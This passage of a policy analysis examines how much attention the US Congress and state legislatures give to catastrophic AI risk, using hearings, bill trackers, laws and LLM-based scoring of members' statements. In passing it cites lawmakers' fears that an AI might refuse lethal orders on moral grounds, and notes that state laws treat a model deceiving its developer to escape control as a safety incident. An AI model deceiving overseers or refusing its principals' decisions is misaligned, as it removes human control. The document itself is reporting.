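Counting members also doesn't show how little time the subject got. Tokuda asked about superintelligence only after questions on agency budgets and on who should pay for infrastructure. Her time was up by then, so she requested written answers. Mowshowitz judged in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that most of the talk was about beating China. The newsletter Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described an awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". Both can be right, since several members raised the risk but the committee spent most of its 100 minutes on other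 subjects. When the committee returned to AI in 2026, Representative André Carson said in his opening statement that the earlier hearing had shown that the stakes of competition with China "could not be higher".

Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford calling the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history", so its share of members at level 3 is better read as a high point for mid-2025 than as an average.

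Ten months later, on 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article reproduced by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, recounts what eight members said, and almost all had different concerns. James Walkinshaw feared that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots. William Timmons asked about fake pornography. John McGuire worried that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let US forces take lethal action. Yassamin Ansari raised the use of AI in the war with Iran, as well as energy and the climate. Eric Burlison wanted to know how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

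Only Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, clearly reached level 3, when he asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, answered that he did not think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat, and Min both predicted upheaval if Congress failed to act, but neither said that people would lose control of AI.

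The drop from four in 14 to one in eight is poor evidence that concern had faded, because the first figure comes from a full transcript and the second from a reporter's selection. Many at the roundtable were also anxious about Mythos, Anthropic's newly disclosed model that finds security flaws. The session does show that when nobody held members to one theme, attention at level 2 was broad and catastrophe was one worry among many.

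### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how participants talked at six "Oversight of AI" hearings held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats had the majority. The hearings covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Twenty-one people testified, and the recordings total 15 hours.

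Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of testimony, mostly about three lines long, into themes. Three framings stood out. The first is that AI promises enormous benefits. Sam Altman spoke of one day curing cancer, and Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, mentioned cancer and climate change. The second is that AI is inevitable. Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies build American values into their systems and that heavy regulation would be foreign to the country's way of doing things.

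The second framing is relevant to the gap between industry and government. Blumenthal, the chairman, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and knew that experts had called for a pause, but he still treated slowing down as unrealistic. Lack of awareness can't explain his position.

Leach argues that the industry supplied these framings and senators took them up. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that both sides used them. To illustrate the framing of AI as inevitable, Leach quotes William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using "the same metaphor". But Booker used it first, at the first hearing, and Dally spoke at the third. Similarly, Senator Chris Coons spoke about Chinese values in AI at the first hearing, four hearings before the testimony of the company head whose warning against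 China's approach opens that part of the study. Senators may have picked up such ideas from industry elsewhere, or already held them.

The make-up of the witness list is also uncertain. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and counts industry representatives as "ten of sixteen participants", or 63%, although 21 people testified, which would make the share 48%. The list classes two academics, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as partly "tech industry", although Bengio had signed the 2023 letter asking AI companies to pause. Stanford HAI put industry's share at 27% for all AI hearings in the same two years.

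Leach openly criticizes the industry, regards AI systems as sophisticated copying machines and sees the pursuit of AGI as driven by hype. That perspective suits a study of how promises of future benefits push present harms, such as bias and energy use, out of the discussion. It is less suited to measuring attention to catastrophe, which Leach does not treat as a separate theme, even though Bengio, Dario Amodei and Stuart Russell, who have all warned of it, appeared at the second hearing. Leach also says that the three framings were common without reporting how many of the 15 hours they took up or how often senators asked about danger.

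### What hearing counts miss

Much of what Congress does to learn about AI happens outside formal hearings. A roundtable like the one in April 2026 may not appear in a list of hearings. Tokuda's question went to the witnesses for written answers, which are easy to overlook. A request for a hearing, such as the August 2026 demand that the heads of AI companies testify, isn't counted until a chair agrees to hold one.

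The largest omission is from 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties organised private sessions for senators. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) lists off-the-record briefings, nine "AI Insight Forums" that autumn, and the first classified briefing for all senators solely on AI. The closed meeting of September 2023 at which technology executives loosely endorsed regulation was one of the forums. The AI Index series does not count these sessions, although a briefing open to all 100 senators arguably takes up more of the Senate's attention than a subcommittee hearing that a handful attend.

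More than 150 experts took part in the forums, according to *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). Adding them to the 131 witnesses of 2023 gives more than 280, which makes the fall to 2025 about 64% instead of 22%. That figure is probably too steep, because the 2025 count would leave out any private sessions held that year. But it does suggest that 2023 was an even bigger peak than the public record shows.

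It is harder to establish what senators took from these sessions. In May 2024 the four organisers, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page "road map" for the Senate's committees. Its introduction acknowledges risks, starting with changes to the workforce and doubts about how existing laws apply, but the document barely mentions existential risk. *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" and a request for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation. Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, noted that critics had faulted the road map for its focus on innovation and lack of detail.

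The private sessions add a great deal to the count at level 1 and, judging by the road map, very little at level 3. But four senators from two parties had to agree on the road map, so it probably leaves out whatever divided them. Without records of the forums, outsiders can't tell how much time participants spent on catastrophe.

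## Counting bills and laws

The text of a bill sets out what its sponsor thinks the government should do, so it is easier to classify than the title of a hearing. But a member of Congress can introduce a bill without persuading any colleague that the subject matters. The number of AI bills is therefore a weak measure of priorities unless researchers sort the bills by how far they advanced.

### What each stage costs

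| Stage | Who has to agree | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | The members writing it | SAFE AI Act, text of 2 December 2026 |
| Introduced | One member | AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July 2026 |
| Reported | A committee chair and most of the committee | 11 bills in summer 2026 |
| Passed by one chamber | The chamber's leaders and a majority of those voting | Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, House, 19 November 2025 |
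| Enacted | Both chambers and, usually, the president | TAKE IT DOWN Act, 19 May 2025 |

Drafting a bill takes staff time, but sponsors can drop a draft without anyone noticing. Once a bill is drafted, introducing it takes almost no extra effort. The 10,488 bills introduced in 2025 come to about 20 per voting member, and the sponsors almost certainly didn't expect most of them to pass.

The count also rises when a bill is introduced, even if the sponsors' attention has not changed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had ready in early June 2026. The draft ran to 269 pages, according to the forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, and seven weeks later its core became a bill, the FRONTIER Act. A count of introduced bills would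 show nothing in June and one bill in July, though the sponsors were working on it throughout.

Committee approval is the first stage that takes scarce resources, because the chair has to give the bill meeting time that other bills also need and members have to go on record. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. That week, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Hawley's bill, on Kennedy's, or on Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

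A law is much stronger evidence of priority than a bill, because both chambers had to find time for it and opponents had several chances to stop it, but some laws pass because nobody objects to them.

### What totals of laws count

Stanford HAI counts 25 federal AI laws from 2016 to 2025, an average of 2.5 a year, and 150 AI laws passed by US states in 2025 alone. The average state therefore passed three AI laws in 2025, slightly more than Congress passed in an average year. The states' combined total is sixty times the federal average, but it covers fifty legislatures. Even the per-state comparison overstates Congress's activity, by an amount that depends on how its 25 laws were spread across the decade, and 2025 was a record year for the states.

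Both totals cover laws "related" to AI, which is level 1. The state laws of 2025 had different aims. Utah restricted chatbots that offer mental health support, Montana protected people's right to own and use computing power without undue government restriction, and California's SB 53 addressed catastrophic risk. A simple total counts all three equally, although Montana's law was meant to limit regulation.

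Stanford HAI also compares the members of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the European Union. Ranking them by number of laws is a poor guide to how strictly they regulate AI. Italy passed its own AI law in September 2025, which adds one to its total. The EU AI Act applies to companies in France and Germany even without a national law.

### Sorting one tracker by level

The law firm Steptoe publishes a list of AI bills in Congress. The 3 August 2026 edition of its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) has 192 entries, of which one was law, ten had passed one chamber and 181 had the status "introduced". The tracker has no category for bills that a committee has reported, so readers can't see which bills have reached that stage, one of the more informative ones. Steptoe also warns that the tracker covers selected topics and leaves out some AI bills.

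The list contains more bills than entries, with 239 bill numbers in total, because 47 entries combine a House bill with its Senate version. The NO FAKES Act, on digital copies of people's voices and faces, has separate entries for 2025 and 2026, while the whole annual defence policy bill has one. Other lists give other totals, so an increase from one list's total to another's does not show a trend. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, mentions "dozens" of AI bills, and the American Action Forum, a think tank, runs a tracker with five categories of its own.

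The table classifies the 192 entries using Steptoe's short descriptions. A bill reaches level 2 if its description identifies a harm from AI that the bill would prevent, measure or compensate for. It reaches level 3 if it is mainly about catastrophic dangers from the most capable models.

| Level | Clear cases | Including doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI in general | 192 (100%) | 192 (100%) |
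| 2. AI harms of any kind | 83 (43%) | 129 (67%) |
| 3. Catastrophic AI risk | 5 (2.6%) | 16 (8.3%) |

At level 2, the clear cases include bills on sexual deepfakes, scams, children's chatbots and software that denies medical claims. About a third of the 46 doubtful cases concern foreign rivals' AI, or their access to American chips and investment. Whether selling a chip to China is an "AI harm" depends on what the buyer does with it. The other 63 entries stay at level 1. These include proposals to use AI to find tax fraud and to study liquid cooling for computers.

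These are the five clear cases at level 3:

- The FRONTIER Act (H.R.9925), from Obernolte and Trahan, would require developers to report catastrophic risks and let the government suspend a model.
- The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R.9917), from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R.9477), also Moran's, would give developers of designated models seven days to report certain events to the Commerce Department.
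- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938), from Hawley and Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control.
- The Secure AI Development Act (S.5061), which Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced in July 2026, would give a government security centre access to a frontier model at least 21 days before its release. It would also set up a risk board and a public register of models.

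A search of the tracker for "catastrophic" or "loss-of-control" would find only the first and fourth, or 1% of the entries. Steptoe's description of the Kill Switch Act mentions only "a certain risk", but the full title of Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) adds "for AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm", which shows that the bill concerns catastrophic risk. Warner's bill is the weakest example of the five because its description refers to "security or safety risks" and much of it concerns cybersecurity.

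The 11 doubtful cases mix catastrophic risk with something else. One bill would let AI companies agree to delay a dangerous model without breaking antitrust law, but the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) presented it first as a defence against foreign firms that copy American models. Another would halt data centre construction until Congress provides for federal review of AI products and protects workers and electricity prices. Two would keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as part of wider rules for the military. Two concern theft of advanced AI, and two would set up a federal centre for AI standards or risk assessment. The other three deal with whistleblowers, prizes for research on making models understandable and reliable, and terrorists' use of generative AI.

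Of the 16 bills, only the terrorism bill had passed a chamber. Ten AI bills in all had passed a chamber, and four of those concerned small businesses or the federal agency that supports them. The only law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. It is a real response to an AI harm, at level 2.

Few bills on any subject pass, so that record does not necessarily show neglect. From January 2025 to the end of August 2026, members introduced 15,557 bills and 103 measures became law, or about 0.7%. At that rate, 239 AI bills would produce one or two laws, and they produced one. The number is too small to prove much, but it gives no sign that AI bills fail unusually often. AI bills made up at least about 1.5% of all bills (Steptoe's list is incomplete), compared with roughly 2% of hearings in 2025.

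The share at level 3 also depends on the date of the edition. Three of the five clear cases arrived in July 2026, so a month earlier the share would have been around 1%. More followed after August. The office of Rep. George Whitesides describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to "Pacing the Frontier", the letter from AI company employees. The bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, track progress in automated AI development. So some lawmakers took up the industry's warning within months, but only seven members were lead sponsors of the five bills in the August list.

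### Laws of unequal weight

One large act can do more about catastrophic risk than a hundred small ones, and the EU AI Act is the clearest example. Since 2 August 2025 it has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with heavier duties for those whose models have "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model.

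In a table of laws passed, all this counts as one law. Counting articles would not help much either, because only one of the Act's 113 articles, Article 55, sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Most of the Act deals with harms at level 2, such as unfair decisions about jobs and credit.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is much narrower. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers have to publish how they manage such risks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 does not let it block a model. But the law applies to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which are all based in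 California, so its effect extends beyond the state.

These laws have a common core. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of agreement on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The details can still affect how close each law comes to level 3. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with the federal draft of June 2026. Under the state laws, a model deceiving its developer to escape control can count as a critical safety incident, but the federal draft left such cases out.

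Counts also miss decisions that produce no law. On 1 July 2025, the Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a large spending bill. If the ban had passed, it could have blocked SB 53 three months later. The vote probably mattered more than most of the AI bills on Steptoe's list.

### The frontier bills of December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had stronger proposals on catastrophic risk than any on the August list. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

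| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
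| Stage | Revision of a bill from July | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act began as a compromise between the parties, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three sponsors from each. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, and placed extra duties on the developers that spent the most on AI. Large developers would have had to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The largest would also have needed an outside organisation to assess, at least every six months, how they handled catastrophic risk. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could have suspended it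 for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one.

In exchange, the July bill would have stopped states from adding their own transparency duties on catastrophic risk. Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a release that Targeted News Service carried on 3 December. The bill would create a licensing system under which developers would need approval to release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act as stronger still, because its tests would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, so it could in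 effect ban fully automated AI research.

Much of this resembles the outline for a law that Amodei had published in November. By then, the most ambitious lawmakers' proposals were close in content to those of the industry's most worried leaders, but lawmakers had made much less progress in turning them into law. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) dates the SAFE outline to 19 November, and Targeted News Service dates the draft text to 2 December. A count of introduced bills would leave out the SAFE proposal. The "SAFE AI Act" in the August tracker is a different bill, by Warner, about sexual deepfakes.

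The bills also had little time. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and sponsors then have to reintroduce them. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The new one may be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after enactment. Even if the president signed it on the new Congress's first day, companies would not face most of its requirements until July 2028.

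Britain has a private member's bill on superintelligence, which means the bill comes from an individual member of Parliament and not from the government. It is unlikely to pass, because the government controls most of Parliament's time and opponents in the House of Commons can often defeat such a bill by talking until the time runs out. The bill probably reflects its sponsor's concern about superintelligence, but it is weak evidence about Parliament's priorities.

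### What the states' output adds

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has enacted no such law, but the state laws count against the idea that politicians in general cannot follow the subject or will not act on it.

These counts don't show that state lawmakers care more about catastrophe than members of Congress do. The 150 state laws of 2025 include SB 53 and may include New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December. Together the two would make up little more than 1% of the laws, a smaller share than the five clear cases among Steptoe's federal bills. The shares are only roughly comparable, since one is of laws and the other of bills, but neither suggests that catastrophe dominates. The finding that no state AI committee's report discussed AI pursuing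 its own goals is consistent with this.

The lengths of the state and federal lists aren't directly comparable either. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) has three categories, while the federal tracker has a fourth for instructions to federal agencies, such as studies and pilot projects. That category holds 118 of the 192 federal entries, so a comparison of the two totals would mostly reflect those instructions.

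The two levels of government also affect each other. A member of Congress may see less need for a federal law once California has acted, or may want one to override California's. Presidential orders against state AI laws and Senate rules that make federal bills easier to block further complicate the comparison. If each legislature counts once, Congress is in the same position as about 47 of the 50 states, which appear to have no frontier law. But those states have less reason than Congress to pass one, because California's law already applies to most frontier developers and few are based in those states.

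## Reading what individual lawmakers say

Most members of Congress neither chair a committee nor lead on an AI bill, so hearings and bills reveal little about what they think. But many have spoken publicly about AI. Researchers can count the words in those statements, use a language model to assess them, or ask the members directly. Counting takes little work but reveals the least, while asking takes the most work and few members answer.

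### Counting mentions

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* describes a search of parliamentary records in 75 countries and territories for "artificial intelligence" in the local languages. Mentions rose 21%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, which was more than nine times the 2016 total.

Each "mention" is a session in which someone used the phrase at least once. A full day's debate on losing control of AI counts as one mention, as does a session in which a member praised a local AI firm in passing. This rule keeps one long debate from dominating the total, but it produces higher counts for parliaments that publish records of many sessions. Spain led in 2024 with 314 mentions, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. Together they accounted for 31% of the world total, though none of them is home to a leading frontier developer. For China, the researchers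 had only one document a year to search, the premier's report on the government's work, so China's count cannot exceed one mention a year.

The count measures attention only at level 1, AI in general, and it misses a speaker who says only "deepfake" or "superintelligence". In the United States, the growth began too early to be a response to the industry's warnings. According to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021), mentions of AI in the congressional record more than tripled between the 2017–18 and 2019–20 Congresses, years before the heads of the frontier developers signed the extinction statement. In committee reports, Stanford HAI found 136 mentions for 2023–24, up from about 74 in the previous Congress.

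The 2026 edition from Stanford HAI includes the series on congressional witnesses but not the one on mentions, so the mention counts stop before the events of 2026. To use them as evidence about risk, a researcher would have to read what speakers said in a random sample of the sessions.

### Scoring every member with a language model

A language model can do that reading for a few hundred dollars. *What Washington Says About AGI*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong on 16 January 2026, covers every sitting member of Congress. The author had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's public statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on three questions:

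- how seriously the member takes AGI (in the author's slang, how "AGI-pilled" the member is);
- how far the member's statements reflect concern about existential risk, which the prompt defined as a risk to humanity and not only to the United States;
- how much the member's position on AI depends on competition with China, from 0 (China is absent or irrelevant) through 50 (one motive among several) to 100 (the only motive).

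Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 members, and the author left them out of the charts. Of the rest, the author judged "roughly 20" to be taking AGI seriously, and the published list has 21 names, each with a short verdict on what the member fears. Five of the 21 worry only about losing an AI race to China, and two more, Senator Elissa Slotkin and Representative Bruce Westerman, worry mostly about that. The table shows what is left without these members, assuming that all 535 seats were filled.

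| Group | Members | Share of 535 seats | Share of the 384 with quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take AGI seriously | 21 | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| Without those worried only about China | 16 | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| Without those worried only or mostly about China | 14 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Worried about safety, with no qualification in the verdict | 8 | 1.5% | 2.1% |

Between 1.5% and 5.5% of members qualify, depending on the definition. The 2.6% is the fairest single figure for concern about what AI itself might do, but that group is mixed. Senator Chris Murphy is included mainly because of his fears about jobs and the "spiritual" effects of AI. Senator Mike Rounds is rated only "somewhat" for safety, although he has warned that people could use AI to create new pandemics, a catastrophic risk by any definition.

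The 2.6% figure for Congress uses a looser standard than the 3.4% of AI researchers who named existential risk in the UCL survey. A member of Congress could get onto this list with a few remarks, whereas the researchers had to name their single greatest worry. The researchers' share would almost certainly have been higher if they had been counted the way members of Congress were, so the similar figures don't show that Congress and the field are about equally worried.

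The author found no split between the parties on taking AGI seriously, and the list has ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. Seven of these members, six of them Republicans, focus on China. Excluding them reveals a split, with nine Democrats, four Republicans and Sanders remaining. Scores for existential risk looked "mostly like noise" across Congress as a whole, but most of the highest scorers were Democrats. On China, members of both parties scored high, and the most conservative were more likely to be concerned only about China. The author also thought moderates might worry less than members at either extreme. A commenter replied that the chart could give that impression simply because Congress has few moderates.

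### How far to trust the scores

*What Washington Says About AGI* calls its results "inherently subjective and noisy" and adds that politicians change their positions constantly. An AI system wrote much of the code. The author cross-checked many of the quotes, finding at least one minor mistake, and spot-checked some of the scores, but did not check the results with a second model. In the comments, the author agreed that doing so would be worthwhile.

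Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found this kind of noise in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, which tested several ways of having models score political texts. When a model is asked directly for a number, its scores cluster around a few values, often multiples of 5 or 10 on a scale of 0 to 100. Different models also agree only moderately at best. If many members score just below the threshold for "takes AGI seriously", a small change in the prompt could move a dozen of them above it.

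The January study averaged all the scores the model might have given, weighted by their probabilities, which is one of the remedies Licht and colleagues recommend. If GPT-4o gives a 60% chance to a score of 90 and a 40% chance to a score of 30, the member gets 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66, where the usual method would give 90. Averaging helps less when a model is overconfident and puts nearly all the probability on one number. Another remedy is to show the model two members' statements at a time, ask which member is more worried, and rank the members from many such comparisons.

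Neither remedy shows that the scores are right. That requires human readers, and *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (Melnyk, Dolny and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to use them. Two political scientists independently sorted 4,203 tweets by senators into those about a problem, those about a solution and the rest, and agreed on 89% of them. The team then set aside about 500 of the tweets and used them only to test its software.

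A high rate of agreement can mislead when the thing being measured is rare. Suppose 14 of the 384 members with quotes really are worried about catastrophe. A lazy coder who marks everyone "not worried" agrees with the truth on 370 members, or 96%, and finds nobody. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

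The lazy coder's 96% agreement is exactly what chance would produce, so kappa is 0. Melnyk and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.84, because their three categories were all common and chance alone would have produced only about 35% agreement.

To check the January study in the same way, two people would read statements from perhaps 100 members without seeing the scores or the members' parties. A random sample of that size would contain only three or four of the worried 14, so it should include extra members with high scores. It should also include some of the 151, with a fresh search for quotes, because the first search may have missed statements they made. A second model would then score the same texts, and the researchers would report kappa for each pair of raters, human or model.

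Until someone does this, members' behaviour can serve as a rough test. The list includes three of the four members who raised loss of control at the June 2025 hearing on China, all but Neal Dunn. It also includes four of the seven lead sponsors of the clearest bills on catastrophic risk in August 2026 (Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal), but not Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan or Mark Warner. The scores therefore pick out many of the members who act on the issue, though Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is older than the list and may have helped put them on it. The three missing sponsors either became more concerned after January or were already concerned but missed by the search.

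The list is out of date. It omits Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who wrote to five senior officials in May 2026 about the security threats from advanced AI (Banks, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reports that in June he urged the administration to consider that AI might come to improve itself without human intervention.

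The models may also be scoring words that the member did not write. Staff have long drafted speeches and press releases, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that they now use chatbots to draft both and to prepare questions for hearings. Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that one of her staff prefers Claude. A study that uses Claude to collect members' statements may therefore collect some that Claude wrote. Statements drafted by staff or chatbots are still evidence of what an office is willing to publish, but they are weaker evidence of what the member thinks about without a prepared text.

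### Asking members and their staff

A journalist at the news site NOTUS tried to solve this problem by asking the members. For *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, published in June 2026, she gathered statements and bills, sorted members by hand into "critical" of AI, "positive" and "mixed", and then emailed them to ask whether they agreed. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements.

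She found enough material to sort 256 members, whereas Claude had found quotes for 384 five months earlier. Members had hardly become quieter over those months, so the number of "silent" members depends heavily on how much evidence a researcher requires.

Her results were much more partisan than those of the January study. Nearly 70% of the Republicans counted as positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats as critical, while fewer than 15% of either party held the opposite view. The two findings are compatible, because NOTUS sorted members largely by whether they wanted more or fewer rules for AI, and a member can take AGI seriously and still oppose regulation. A journalist could cite one study to argue that AI risk is a partisan issue and the other to argue that it isn't, but neither tests whether the parties differ in how much they know about catastrophic risk.

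An older survey suggests that the parties differ more over AI policy than over AI's dangers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT became widely known.

| Agree that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
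| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Officials of both parties gave similar answers about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were more supportive of nearly every policy. Majorities expected more surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%). In the main results, the question closest to catastrophe was about war between great powers, and 24% answered "don't know". These officials have no say over frontier developers, and 57% thought it unlikely that they would have to make any decisions about AI in the next few years. The survey is useful mainly for showing how fast politicians' views can change, since support for regulation among Republicans rose 25 points in a year.

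Pollsters reach congressional staff more easily than members, and the news outlet Punchbowl regularly surveys senior aides. In April 2026, 11% of respondents to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought that a federal AI framework was likely to pass in this Congress, compared with 43% for legislation to protect children online and 48% for the farm bill. In a 2024 edition, 13% had expected a law on AI regulation that year. The fall from 13% to 11% is not meaningful, because the questions differed and the samples are small. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), for example, had 85 respondents, and at that size chance alone can move a figure of 11% by about seven points either way.

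More importantly, aides were asked for a forecast. Even an aide who was very worried about AI would answer pessimistically if they thought Congress couldn't act, so the 11% is evidence of an expected action gap and doesn't bear on awareness or priority.

Another survey of aides, by CNCT Capitol Pulse, found that 57% wanted a mix of federal and state rules for AI, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reported almost identical support in the two parties, at 57.5% of Republican aides and 57% of Democratic aides. These aides were stating a preference about who should regulate AI, which someone worried only about deepfakes could share.

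The Institute for Security and Technology's survey, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, does ask about catastrophe. Most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and "a sizable minority" feared that AI would escape human control. But people who work on national security think about disasters as part of their job, so their answers can't be used to infer what a typical legislator thinks. The most useful survey still to be done would ask members of Congress and their senior staff the UCL team's question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and promise them anonymity.

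### Joint letters

A joint letter shows that each signer, or at least each signer's office, accepted a specific text. On 13 May 2026, Rep. Bob Latta (2026), an Ohio Republican, and 34 other House members wrote to Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, in response to Mythos, Anthropic's model that finds security flaws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported 32 signers that day, but the final letter has 35 (19 Republicans and 16 Democrats), or 8% of the House.

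Most of the letter concerns ordinary software. The signers asked the government to plan for a flood of newly discovered flaws, help the operators of critical infrastructure fix them, and give trusted defenders early access to the new models. These requests count as level 2 attention to AI risk. The sixth of the seven requests goes further. In it, the signers asked for a process to detect sudden jumps in what models can do, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and "AI research and development", the ability that lets AI systems build their successors. Ten weeks later, employees of frontier developers centred their own letter on that last ability.

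The letter never mentions AI escaping human control, so a member could sign it out of concern for hospital computers alone. Its request that agencies be ready "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance" seems designed to let people with different expectations sign.

Only five of the 35 were on the January list: Lieu, Moran, Bill Foster, Don Beyer and Raja Krishnamoorthi. All five are among the 14 members the author judged to be worried about more than China, and none of the five House members focused on China signed. This gives the January scores some support, though the numbers are very small. The count for Congress remains uncertain, ranging from 14 members if none of the other 30 signatures reflects concern about catastrophe to 44, or 8.2% of Congress, if all of them do.

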